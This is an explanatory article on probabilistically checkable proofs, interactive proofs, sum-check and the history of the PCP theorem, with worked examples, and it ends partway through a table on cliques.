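# Probabilistically checkable proofs, the PCP theorem and the checking of hard claims

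## What it takes to check a proof

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. According to the theorem, anyone with an ordinary formal proof can mechanically rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. A correctly rewritten proof always passes. If the claim is false, the checker will probably detect this, whatever the supposed proof contains. The number of bits the checker reads is the same whether the original proof is one page long or a million.

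Two papers from 1992, both published in journals in 1998, prove the PCP theorem. *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998) defined probabilistically checkable proofs in their present form and reduced the number of bits the checker must read to a slowly growing quantity. *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* (Arora, Lund and colleagues, 1998) then reduced it to a constant. The theorem's best-known consequence is that for many optimization problems, finding a nearly best solution is as hard as finding the best. The theorem also bears on whether a judge with little time or skill can check the claims of a much stronger party, a question researchers now ask about AI systems.

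### Formulas, witnesses and NP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of n symbols, it takes at most about n^c steps for some fixed number c. Theorists call a problem feasible if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it. This is a crude standard, because an algorithm that takes n^50 steps meets it and is still impractical. But exponential functions do grow much faster than polynomials. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n has 31 digits.

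The problem that recurs throughout this subject is 3SAT. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, a survey from 2002, gives a small instance:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₄)

Each variable is either true or false, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is a clause with at most three entries, and it holds if at least one entry is true. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. Here the last clause holds only if x₄ is true. Making x₁ and x₂ true satisfies the other two clauses, and x₃ can be either true or false. Such an assignment is a witness, a short piece of evidence that lets someone else check the answer "yes" quickly.

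Finding the witness was easy because six of the sixteen possible assignments work. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 assignments, too many to try in turn, and only one of them may work, or none. Checking a proposed assignment is still easy, because it only requires substituting the values and going through the clauses once.

Some methods are faster than trying everything. In October 2026, an AI system produced a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This conjecture from 1999 held that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* explains for lay readers that the work still grows enormously with the size of the formula, but more slowly than researchers had assumed.

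NP is the class of problems that share this feature of 3SAT, that every yes-answer has a witness of polynomial length which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The definition doesn't require witnesses for no-answers, and nobody knows a kind of short, easily checked evidence that works for every unsatisfiable formula. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is the question of whether everything easy to check is also easy to solve, which RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP* illustrates with sudoku. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. On November 23, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This result does not settle whether P equals NP, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott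 Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

In a formal system of mathematics where a program can check each step, the question "does this statement have a proof of at most N symbols?" is in NP, with the proof itself as the witness. 3SAT is NP-complete, which means that an efficient procedure translates any problem in NP into it. Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009) explains that for any statement and any N, there is therefore a 3SAT formula, of length polynomial in N, that is satisfiable exactly when the statement has a proof of at most N symbols. A better way to check satisfying assignments is thus a better way to check any formal proof.

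### Prover, verifier and error

Complexity theorists describe checking in terms of two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover tries to convince the verifier of a claim. It may have unlimited computing power, and it may be dishonest. The verifier is limited to polynomial time, or to reading only a small part of what the prover supplies.

Two numbers describe how well the arrangement works. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim that is properly proved. Soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. It therefore covers even the most cunning false proof, which makes it much more useful than an average over typical mistakes. In the ordinary definition of NP, completeness is 1 and soundness error is 0, because the verifier reads the whole proof and uses no randomness.

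A verifier that reads only a few bits of a proof cannot check a hard claim with certainty. Suppose it always read the same ten bits. Anyone could then try all 1,024 settings of those bits and learn, without a proof, whether any of them would make the verifier accept, so the problem would have been easy from the start. The verifier therefore has to pick its positions at random and tolerate some chance of error.

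That chance is less of a burden than it looks, because repetition shrinks it fast. Take a verifier with completeness 1 and soundness error 1/2, and run it 20 times with fresh coin tosses, rejecting if any run rejects. A false claim survives with probability at most 1/2 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is 1 in 1,048,576. O’Donnell (2005), in *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation*, takes the example to 100 runs and an error of 2^-100. The runs multiply in this way because the proof lies fixed on the page before the coins fall. (A prover who answers questions as they come, as in the interactive proofs of 1985, is a different matter.)

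Completeness of exactly 1 helps too. If a correct proof passed each run with probability 0.99, it would pass all 20 only about 82 percent of the time.

### Why skimming fails

Repeating a random check works poorly on an ordinary proof if each check consists of reading a random line. Suppose a proof has a million lines and one false step. A reader who picks 20 lines at random has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the false step, and would have to read half the proof to have an even chance. Each random line has a 999,999 in a million chance of missing the false step, so repetition lowers the overall chance of missing it very slowly.

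A dishonest prover needs only one false step. Sudan points to the trick proofs that 1 = 2, in which every line is sound but one. If the proof is written as an assignment to a 3SAT formula, a bad assignment violates some clause, and anyone who knows which clause can expose the error by pointing to three bits. But the verifier does not know which clause. If it checks one at random, its chance of catching a bad assignment may be as low as 1 in the number of clauses, because many unsatisfiable formulas have an assignment that satisfies every clause except one. Bun (2023), in *PCP Theorem, Hardness of Approximation*, gives an extreme case, a formula on n variables that consists only of "x₁ and not x₁". The formula is unsatisfiable, but a verifier that samples random bits of the assignment, and rejects only if those bits violate a clause, will accept unless it samples the first bit.

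The proof can be rewritten in a format that spreads any error over most of it. Copying lines many times is not enough, as Arora observes, because a dishonest prover can submit a text in which the bad line was never copied. The verifier must be able to test for the redundancy. Error-correcting codes use a similar kind of redundancy. They store a message as a longer string, chosen so that the strings for any two different messages differ in a large fraction of their positions. The original proof of the PCP theorem uses codes built from polynomials.

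### Polynomials that rarely agree

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. For a prime p, the numbers 0 to p − 1 form such a field when one replaces each sum, difference, or product with its remainder after division by p. If p = 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1.

Suppose the message is the list 3, 4, 0. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 takes these values at x = 0, 1 and 2, namely x² + 3. The encoding is the list of the polynomial's values at all seven points of the field. If the last entry of the message changes from 0 to 1, the polynomial becomes 5x² + 3x + 3, and the two encodings compare as follows.

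| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5x² + 3x + 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Changing one entry out of three altered five positions out of seven. At least five positions had to change, because the difference between the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, and it has a root wherever they agree. Dividing out a factor x − r for each root r lowers the degree by one, so there can be at most two roots. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. The argument depends on working in a field. With remainders modulo 6, where 2 × 3 is 0, the polynomial x² − x has four roots (0, 1, 3 and 4).

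The effect grows stronger in larger fields. A message of 1,000 entries gives a polynomial of degree at most 999. Over the field with 1,000,003 elements, the encodings of two different messages agree in fewer than one position in a thousand, even if the messages differ in only one entry, so comparing the encodings at one random position will almost always tell them apart.

Proof checking needs the same fact for polynomials in several variables, and there it goes by the name of the Schwartz-Zippel lemma. Let f be a polynomial in m variables, of total degree d, over a field F with |F| elements, and suppose f is not identically zero. Then a point chosen at random satisfies

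Pr[f(x₁, …, x_m) = 0] ≤ d / |F|.

The polynomial f = xy over the field of seven elements vanishes when either variable is 0, which happens at 13 of the 49 points. The lemma's upper bound is 14. Moshkovitz (2010) notes that no better bound holds in general, because a polynomial of degree d that depends on only one of its variables can vanish for d values of that variable.

*The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (Smith, 2024) proves the lemma by induction on the number of variables. The proof groups the terms of f by powers of x₁ and takes i to be the highest power whose coefficient, a polynomial in the other variables, is not identically zero. That coefficient has degree at most d − i, so by induction it vanishes at a random choice of the other variables with probability at most (d − i)/|F|. If it does not vanish, f becomes a polynomial of degree i in x₁ alone, which has at most i roots, so a random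 x₁ is a root with probability at most i/|F|. The two probabilities add up to at most d/|F|.

Using more variables keeps the polynomial's degree low. Storing a million values with one variable can require a degree of 999,999. With six variables, the values fit on a grid of ten points in each direction, and a total degree of 54 is enough. Even over a field of only 101 elements, two different polynomials of this degree differ in at least 46% of positions. However, the table of values then has about 10^12 entries, roughly the square of the original length, which is still polynomial in that length.

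An assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula can still be encoded correctly, so encoding alone does not expose a false claim. Arora splits the verifier's remaining work into two checks, first that the table is close to a valid encoding and then that the encoded assignment satisfies the formula. The hard part of proving the theorem is doing both while reading only a few random entries of the table.

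### The theorem

The definition makes the verifier's budget explicit. The verifier receives a claim x of n symbols, which it may read in full, and a proof that it can open at any position it likes. It tosses at most r(n) coins. From the claim and the coins it works out at most q(n) positions, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects, all in polynomial time. Each look at one position is a query. A problem belongs to the class PCP[r, q] if some verifier within this budget meets two conditions:

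- If the answer for x is yes, there is a proof that the verifier accepts whatever the coins show.
- If the answer is no, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever proof it receives.

The second condition applies only to false claims, so the verifier may still accept a flawed proof of a true claim. The figure 1/2 is a convention. Arora and Barak point out in *Computational Complexity* that any other fixed error between 0 and 1 defines the same class if constant factors in r and q are ignored, because repeating the check can reduce one error to another.

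In this notation the ordinary definition of NP reads NP = PCP[0, poly(n)], with no coins and a polynomial number of queries. The PCP theorem is the statement

NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)].

Here O(log n) means at most some fixed multiple of the logarithm of n, and O(1) means at most some fixed number. A problem's yes-answers have witnesses checkable in polynomial time if and only if they have proofs that a verifier can check with logarithmically many coin tosses and a constant number of queries.

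The limit on coins also limits the length of the proof. A verifier that tosses c·log₂ n coins has only n^c possible runs, so it can look at no more than q·n^c different positions across all of them, and the proof need be no longer than that. The limit on runs also gives the easy half of the equation, that every problem with proofs of this kind is in NP, because an ordinary verifier can read the entire proof and go through all n^c runs in turn, accepting if every run accepts. The two papers of 1992 proved the other half, that every problem in NP has proofs of this kind.

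Later work reduced the number of queries to three, with an error close to 1/2, and Arora puts the error at 2^-100 for a reader who examines 300 bits. He imagines a mathematician circulating a proof of several thousand pages that would take colleagues years to read. A computer could rewrite the proof for this kind of checking, but only if the mathematician had first written it in a formal axiomatic system. O'Donnell cautions, against the more enthusiastic accounts, that the theorem reduces how much of the proof the verifier reads, not necessarily its running time. The calculations the verifier makes before its first query can take longer than checking the original proof would have.

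## Questioning provers, 1985 to 1991

The PCP theorem grew out of research on interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks questions and a prover answers them. Each question may depend on the answers so far. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They compared an NP witness to a proof "written down in a book", whose author has to answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to one "explained in class", where students can ask about the steps that puzzle them.

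In their definition, the verifier can toss coins, completeness is close to 1 and the soundness error is tiny. The verifier has to trust only its own coins. It needs them because the prover could otherwise work out every question beforehand and send all the answers in one message, which would be an ordinary NP witness.

In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), Babai compares this system with one he had proposed independently in 1985, in which King Arthur is the verifier and Merlin is the prover. Merlin sees each of Arthur's coin tosses as it happens, whereas the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues can keep its tosses hidden. Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that any protocol with hidden coins has an equivalent with public coins that uses two extra messages. This refuted the belief of Goldwasser and colleagues that hidden coins made the verifier stronger.

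This is surprising because the best-known early example seems to depend entirely on secrecy. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A relabelling is a short witness that two graphs are isomorphic, but there is no obvious witness that they are not. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof instead:

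1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by a coin toss, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover answers which graph it came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks the same as a shuffled copy of the other, so any prover is right with probability 1/2. With m shuffled graphs, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^-m. The verifier is convinced that the graphs are not isomorphic without learning where they differ.

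### Catching a false count

In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall a general belief that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, was not much larger than NP. In particular, theorists doubted that a prover could convince a verifier that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A prover can easily show that a formula is satisfiable by giving one satisfying assignment, but the claim that none exists covers all 2^n assignments to the formula's n variables.

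The belief lasted until the end of 1989. On November 27 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends a way for several separate provers to prove the value of a matrix's permanent. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computing it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. By December 11 a group in Chicago had a version with one prover, which they announced by e-mail on December 13.

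The protocol of Lund and colleagues repeatedly merges two claims into one. Suppose the prover has stated the permanents of two n × n matrices A and B, and at least one value is wrong. The verifier asks for the permanent of (1 − z)A + zB as a polynomial in z, which has degree at most n. The prover's polynomial must match the stated values at z = 0 and z = 1, and since at least one of those is wrong, the polynomial must be wrong too. A wrong polynomial agrees with the right one for at most n values of z, so after the verifier picks z at random, the prover is almost certainly left with a false claim about a single matrix. The verifier can break a permanent down into permanents of smaller matrices, merge the claims about them, and continue until only a 1 × 1 matrix remains, whose permanent the verifier can read off.

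Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, soon found that the permanent was unnecessary and that the same method could count satisfying assignments directly. This version, now called the sum-check protocol, is easiest to follow on a small formula:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃)

If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ is free. If x₁ is false, x₂ must be true and x₃ is free. So four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, and the prover tries to convince the verifier that the count is 4.

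The verifier begins with arithmetization, which turns the formula into a polynomial that agrees with it on 0/1 inputs. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes ab. Since "a or b" means that a and b are not both false, it becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or a + b − ab. The whole formula becomes

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

P equals 1 at the four satisfying assignments and 0 at the other four, so its eight values add up to 4. P is also defined at points that are not assignments, such as those with x₁ = 5, and the verifier will use its values there. All the arithmetic below is modulo 101.

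In round 1, the verifier asks for the polynomial in X obtained by setting x₁ = X and summing P over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. Summing the left bracket over x₂ = 0 and 1 gives X + 1, and summing the right bracket over x₃ gives 2 − X. An honest prover therefore sends (X + 1)(2 − X), or −X² + X + 2. This polynomial equals 2 at both 0 and 1, and the two values add up to 4, as they should. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes the polynomial's value there, −18, which is 83 modulo 101. The prover now claims that the four values of P with x₁ = 5 add up to 83.

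**Round 2.** With x₁ fixed at 5 and x₂ = X, summing over x₃ gives 12X + 86. The values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 86 and 98, which add up to 184, or 83 modulo 101. The verifier picks X = 10 and computes the value 206, or 4 modulo 101.

**Round 3.** With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 10, the prover sends P as a polynomial in x₃ alone, 27X + 39. Its values at 0 and 1 are 39 and 66, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. The verifier picks 7 for x₃ and computes the polynomial's value there, which is 26 modulo 101.

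No sum is left, so the verifier can check this last value without help. It substitutes the three numbers into P and gets (5 + 10 − 50)(1 − 5 + 35) = −35 × 31 = −1085, which is 26 modulo 101, so it accepts.

A dishonest prover might claim that there are 5 satisfying assignments. The honest first message would fail at once, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 2, and a good choice is the honest one plus 2X − X². The table shows both provers with the same random numbers.

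| | Honest prover, claim 4 | Dishonest prover, claim 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | −X² + X + 2 | −2X² + 3X + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Value at 5 | 83 | 68 |
| Second message | 12X + 86 | −3X + 86 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 86 + 98 = 83 | 86 + 83 = 68 |
| Value at 10 | 4 | 56 |
| Third message | 27X + 39 | 79X + 39 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 39 + 66 = 4 | 39 + 17 = 56 |
| Value at 7 | 26 | 87 |
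| P(5, 10, 7) | 26, accept | 26, reject |

The dishonest prover passes every check along the way, but each time it has to replace one false claim with another about a smaller sum. Its final claim is that P(5, 10, 7) is 87, but the verifier can see that the value is 26.

The prover can escape detection only if a false message agrees with the honest one at the number the verifier picks, because the remaining claim is then true and the prover can answer honestly. In round 1 both polynomials have degree at most 2, so they agree on at most 2 of the 101 numbers. Here they agree at 0 and 2, the roots of 2X − X². In rounds 2 and 3 the degree is at most 1, so they agree on at most one number. The chance of escaping is therefore at most 2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 4/101, just under 4 percent. A general bound from Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive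 Protocols*, multiplies the number of variables by the highest degree in any of them and would give 6/101. The prover in the table can escape with probability almost 4/101, because its false messages agree with the honest ones at as many points as the degrees allow.

The prover must send the first message before learning the first random number. A prover who already knew that the number would be 5 could add 56(X − 5) to the honest first message. The values at 0 and 1 would then add up to 5, and the value at 5 would still be correct. The prover could answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept the false claim.

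Trying all eight assignments would have been quicker for a formula this small. But a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses has 2^300 assignments, too many to try. The protocol then uses a prime just above 2^300 instead of 101, so that different counts stay different. The verifier receives 300 polynomials with at most 3,300 coefficients in total, each a number of up to 91 digits. An ordinary computer can do this arithmetic easily. The soundness error is at most 3,000 divided by the prime, which is less than 1 in 10^86. If the prover claims that the count is 0, the verifier is checking that the formula has no satisfying assignment, which theorists had thought interactive proofs couldn't establish.

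The honest prover's job is much harder, because its first message depends on sums over 2^299 assignments. Lund and colleagues showed that a prover able to solve counting problems is strong enough, and in 1991 nobody knew how to use a weaker one, even to prove only that a formula is unsatisfiable. A prover can therefore be strong enough to discover that a claim is true but too weak to prove it in this way.

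### IP = PSPACE

The December 13 announcement started a race to find out which problems have interactive proofs. Babai thinks somewhat more than a dozen people joined. The race ended on December 26, when Shamir sent an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE".

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, since an algorithm can try every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory. It also contains problems that look much harder, such as deciding whether a statement like "for every x there is a y such that for every z the formula holds" is true. This is like deciding who wins a game in which one player chooses the "there is" variables and the opponent chooses the "for every" variables. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the claims a polynomial-time verifier can check through interaction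 and coin tosses are exactly those in PSPACE.

Researchers already knew that IP could not be larger than PSPACE, because an algorithm can go through the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time and compute the best prover's chance of success using only polynomial memory. The difficult part was finding interactive proofs for everything in PSPACE. In arithmetization, "there is an x" becomes a sum over x = 0 and x = 1, which sum-check can handle, but "for every x" becomes a product of the values at 0 and 1, which doubles the degree of the polynomial. After 50 such products the degree may have grown by a factor of 2^50, and the prover's messages would be too long to read.

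Shamir solved this by rewriting the statement before arithmetizing it. After each "for every", he replaced each variable introduced so far with a new copy and added a condition that the copy equals the original. Each variable then passes through at most two products, so the degrees stay low, and the statement grows to at most about the square of its original length. The values can still be as large as 2^(2^n), so the prover first names a prime below 2^n that does not divide the final value, and both sides work modulo that prime.

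One reason for the surprise was the size of the jump. Babai admits he had thought it plausible that IP did not even include the problem of proving a formula unsatisfiable. Theorists also had apparent evidence for this low estimate, and it came from oracles, which are black boxes that answer questions. Most proofs in complexity theory at the time remained valid if every party could consult the same oracle. Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle for which some statements of the "no satisfying assignment" kind have no interactive proof, and this seemed to rule out the usual methods. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) later showed that the same is true of almost all oracles, even with several provers.

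These results do not contradict Shamir's theorem, because arithmetization is not one of the usual methods. It needs the text of the formula, since it replaces each "and" by a multiplication, and an oracle offers no text to work on. (For the same reason, proofs of this kind fail when the claim depends on the verdicts of a black-box judge, such as a person.)

### Provers who cannot confer

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and two co-authors (*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, 1988) had meanwhile changed the rules in another way, by letting the verifier question two provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start. Their motive was cryptographic. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier of a claim and reveals nothing else. Such proofs for all of NP had relied on the unproved assumption that certain functions are hard to invert, but using two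 separated provers removed the need for any such assumption.

Separating the provers also changes what a verifier can check. A single prover can adapt each answer to all the verifier's earlier questions. The dishonest prover in the sum-check example did this when it chose its second message to fit the number 5. It could not have done so if it had needed to write all its answers in a table before the first question.

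Two provers can take the place of such a table. The verifier puts all its questions to Prover 1, then picks one at random and puts it to Prover 2. Prover 2 receives only that question, so its strategy amounts to a fixed table with one answer for each possible question. If Prover 1 departs from that table on even one of 100 questions, the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of noticing. If this happens in each of 1,000 repetitions, the chance that the verifier never notices is at most about 1 in 23,000. Babai and colleagues point out that the provers can talk to each other between repetitions without affecting this result, because the chance of detection in each round is the same whatever happened earlier.

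The converse also holds. *Probablistically Checkable Proofs* (Beame and Re, 2004) describes how to write a prover's whole strategy as a table that lists its reply after every possible conversation. The table is exponentially long, but the verifier looks at only polynomially many places in it. MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs, is therefore the same as PCP[poly(n), poly(n)]. The fixed proofs that the definition of a PCP requires were first used in this field to describe provers who cannot communicate with each other.

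### Exponentially long proofs

On January 17, 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund circulated a twenty-page manuscript proving that the class MIP equals NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP. Each yes-answer in NEXP has a witness of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The polynomial-time verifier does not have time to read the whole witness, but it can still check it.

Shamir's theorem leaves open whether interactive proofs ever cover a problem that is truly infeasible, since nobody had proved that PSPACE differs from P. For NEXP there is no such doubt, because it provably contains problems outside P. (If randomized algorithms count as feasible too, the doubt returns. Babai and colleagues note that nobody had ruled out that they can solve everything in NEXP.)

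The proof starts by translating the problem into 3SAT. The resulting formula has exponentially many variables and clauses, but a short program can compute any clause from its number. A witness is an assignment A, a table with one bit for each variable. The verifier must check whether A satisfies every clause. Checking clauses at random would fail, as it does for ordinary proofs, because A may violate only one clause.

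Sum-check lets the verifier check all the clauses at once. For each clause, the verifier defines a quantity that is 0 if A satisfies the clause and nonzero otherwise. It squares these quantities so that they cannot cancel, and asks the provers to show that the squares add up to 0. Sum-check reduces checking this exponentially long sum to evaluating one polynomial at one random point. The verifier needs only three values of A to do this, one for each entry in a clause.

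The random point will have coordinates like 5 and 10, where a table of truth values has no entries, so the provers have to extend the table. A polynomial is multilinear if no variable appears in it to a power above 1, and every table of values at 0/1 points extends to exactly one multilinear polynomial. For example, the truth table of "or" extends to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which equals −35 at (5, 10).

Dishonest provers might use a table that does not come from any multilinear polynomial. The error bound for sum-check would then fail, because it relies on the fact that two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. So the verifier first tests the table by picking random lines parallel to the axes, reading several entries along each, and checking that they fit a linear function. The values of a multilinear polynomial always do, since only one variable changes along such a line.

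No test with few queries can show that the table is exactly multilinear, since a single altered entry would almost certainly go unnoticed. What the verifier can establish is that the table is close to a multilinear polynomial. Babai gives the exact statement for a table with m variables, each of which takes N values. Call a line bad if every linear function disagrees with the table on more than a fraction δ of its points. If in each direction fewer than a fraction ε of the lines are bad, and ε and δ are small enough, then some multilinear polynomial agrees with the table on all but a fraction

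3m²(ε + δ + 1/N)

of its entries. The factor 3m² means that the verifier must test the lines much more finely than the closeness it wants to end up with.

The key step in the proof shows that if a multilinear polynomial g agrees with the table on at least half of the points, it must agree on nearly all of them. Along a line that is not bad, the table nearly follows a single linear function. If this function differs from g anywhere on the line, it can agree with g at no more than one point, because two different linear functions meet at most once. The table then disagrees with g on almost the entire line. Adding every point that shares a line with a point of disagreement therefore barely enlarges the set of disagreements. But a geometric inequality guarantees that any set containing at most half the grid grows in this way by a factor of at least 1 + 1/(2m). Both can be true only if the set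 of disagreements is tiny.

The rest of the argument only requires the table to be close to a multilinear polynomial. Sum-check ends with three queries to the table, each at a random point, so the chance of hitting an altered entry is at most three times the fraction of altered entries. Apart from that small chance, the answers are the same as the polynomial would give. Low-degree testing began with this multilinearity test. Babai, Fortnow and Lund observed that nearly the same proof covers polynomials of higher degree, and Mario Szegedy soon found a more efficient version of the test.

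### One PC and a herd of supercomputers

Some of this work came from an interest in unreliable programs. Lund and colleagues point out that their verifier can query a program instead of a prover. Given a program that supposedly computes permanents, and one of its outputs, the verifier will conclude with high confidence either that the output is correct or that the program gives a wrong answer on some input. This is an example of what Manuel Blum called program checking, which lets a user trust particular answers from a program without understanding it.

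Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, scaled the result about NEXP down to NP so that it could be used to check long proofs and computations. Their examples include the Four Color Theorem, whose proof relied on two weeks of computer time, and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof ran to an estimated 15,000 pages written by many people. They also consider a tape that supposedly contains the output of a huge computation. Rerunning the computation would not reveal a systematic error in the software.

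"Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time" (1991) showed that anyone with a formal proof of length N can turn it, in polynomial time, into a "transparent" proof, which a verifier can check in time bounded by a fixed power of log N. Logarithms are small even for enormous proofs, and the paper notes that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300. For any ε > 0, the rewriting can be done in time N^(1+ε), so it barely lengthens the proof if ε is small. But checking then takes time (log N)^(O(1/ε)), so a shorter proof takes longer to check.

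The construction behind MIP = NEXP would have given much longer proofs. It uses one variable for each bit of a table position, so a witness of a million bits needs about 20 variables. For sum-check to work, the number of values per variable must grow with the square of the number of variables. With 400 values for each of the 20 variables, the extended table has about 10^52 entries. Babai and colleagues used fewer variables and allowed a higher degree in each. The six-variable encoding of a million values described earlier takes this approach and has only about 10^12 entries.

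The abstract describes the practical hope that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". The supercomputers may run extremely powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, and since the same checker works for every task, it is worth examining thoroughly. Walfish and Blumberg open their survey, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, with this quotation and apply it to people who rent computing power on machines they don't control.

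The PC can do this only if the claim, meaning the description of the task together with its input and output, is written in an error-correcting code. The checker cannot read the whole claim in polylogarithmic time, and without the code it could not tell the claim from a slightly different one. A supercomputer could then supply a correct proof that some other input gives the stated output. With the code, a few random queries are enough to tell two claims apart. If the checker accepts a text that is not quite a valid codeword, the unique valid codeword close to it encodes a true claim.

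Somebody reliable has to encode the input, which takes at least as long as reading it once. This hardly matters for a short theorem with a long proof, because the checker could simply read the theorem. But inputs and outputs in computing are often long. Babai and colleagues add that a theorem in topology would also be long if its statement had to include all the definitions and background it relies on.

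A second limit is that the checker checks the computation only as the user has specified it. If the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted, even a flawless transparent proof will establish the wrong thing.

The supercomputer can supply a program that computes any requested bit of the transparent proof, so it doesn't have to store the whole proof. Like a single prover, this program could cheat by adapting its answers to earlier questions. The user can check for this in the same way as with provers, by running a separate copy of the program, asking it one of the questions chosen at random, and comparing the answers.

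In PCP notation, this result places NP inside PCP[polylog(n), polylog(n)] (Harsha and Sridharan 2007, *PCPs*), with proofs of polynomial length. Uriel Feige and four co-authors independently scaled down the NEXP result for a different purpose, and needed only about log n · log log n coin flips and queries. The number of queries still grew with the length of the proof. Arora and Safra reduced it further by composition, in which a second, shorter proof shows that the verifier would have accepted the answers to its queries.

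### Entangled provers

All of these results assume that the provers share only a strategy, but provers could also share entangled quantum particles. When each prover measures its own particles, the results can be correlated in ways that no strategy agreed in advance could produce. The provers still cannot send each other messages, but the correlations can help them give matching answers to false claims, so a protocol that is sound against ordinary provers may fail against entangled ones. For years it was unclear whether entanglement would make multi-prover proofs weaker or stronger. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and co-authors proved that MIP* = RE, where MIP* is the version of MIP with entangled provers. RE is the class of problems for which a program can eventually confirm every yes-answer, though it may run forever when the answer is no. The standard example is whether a given program ever halts,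 which no algorithm can decide. Two entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program halts, no matter how long it takes. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026) studied provers that can leak some bits to each other. For any polynomial number of leaked bits fixed in advance, they constructed protocols with longer questions that remain sound, both for NEXP with ordinary provers and for RE with entangled ones. But if the provers can pass each other more bits than the verifier's questions contain, they can act as a single prover, and the verifier can check nothing beyond PSPACE.

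## Arora and Safra's new description of NP, 1991 to 1992

Uriel Feige and his co-authors had reduced the number of coin flips and queries because they wanted to prove that some optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The link between proof checking and approximation therefore came before the PCP theorem. *The PCP Theorem* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains this order of events and adds that nobody would have put so much effort into counting coin flips and queries without an application.

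The application was to cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph where every two are joined by an edge, like a group of people who all know each other. Finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. In 1991 the best polynomial-time approximation could be off by a factor of about n/(log n)² on a graph with n vertices, or roughly 2,500 for a million vertices. Nobody had shown that it was hard to approximate the size even to within 1 percent.

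Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, showed how to turn a verifier into a graph whose largest clique measures how likely the verifier is to accept the best possible proof. According to O'Donnell, in *A history of the PCP Theorem*, Anne Condon had already used interactive proofs earlier in 1991 to show that a problem about products of matrices is hard to approximate, but her result received little credit.

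### A graph made from a verifier

Consider a verifier that tosses two coins and then reads two bits of a four-bit proof p₁p₂p₃p₄.

| Coins | Bits read | Accepts if they are | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | p₁, p₂ | equal | 00, 11 |
| HT | p₂, p₃ | equal | 00, 11 |
| TH | p₃, p₄ | equal | 00, 11 |
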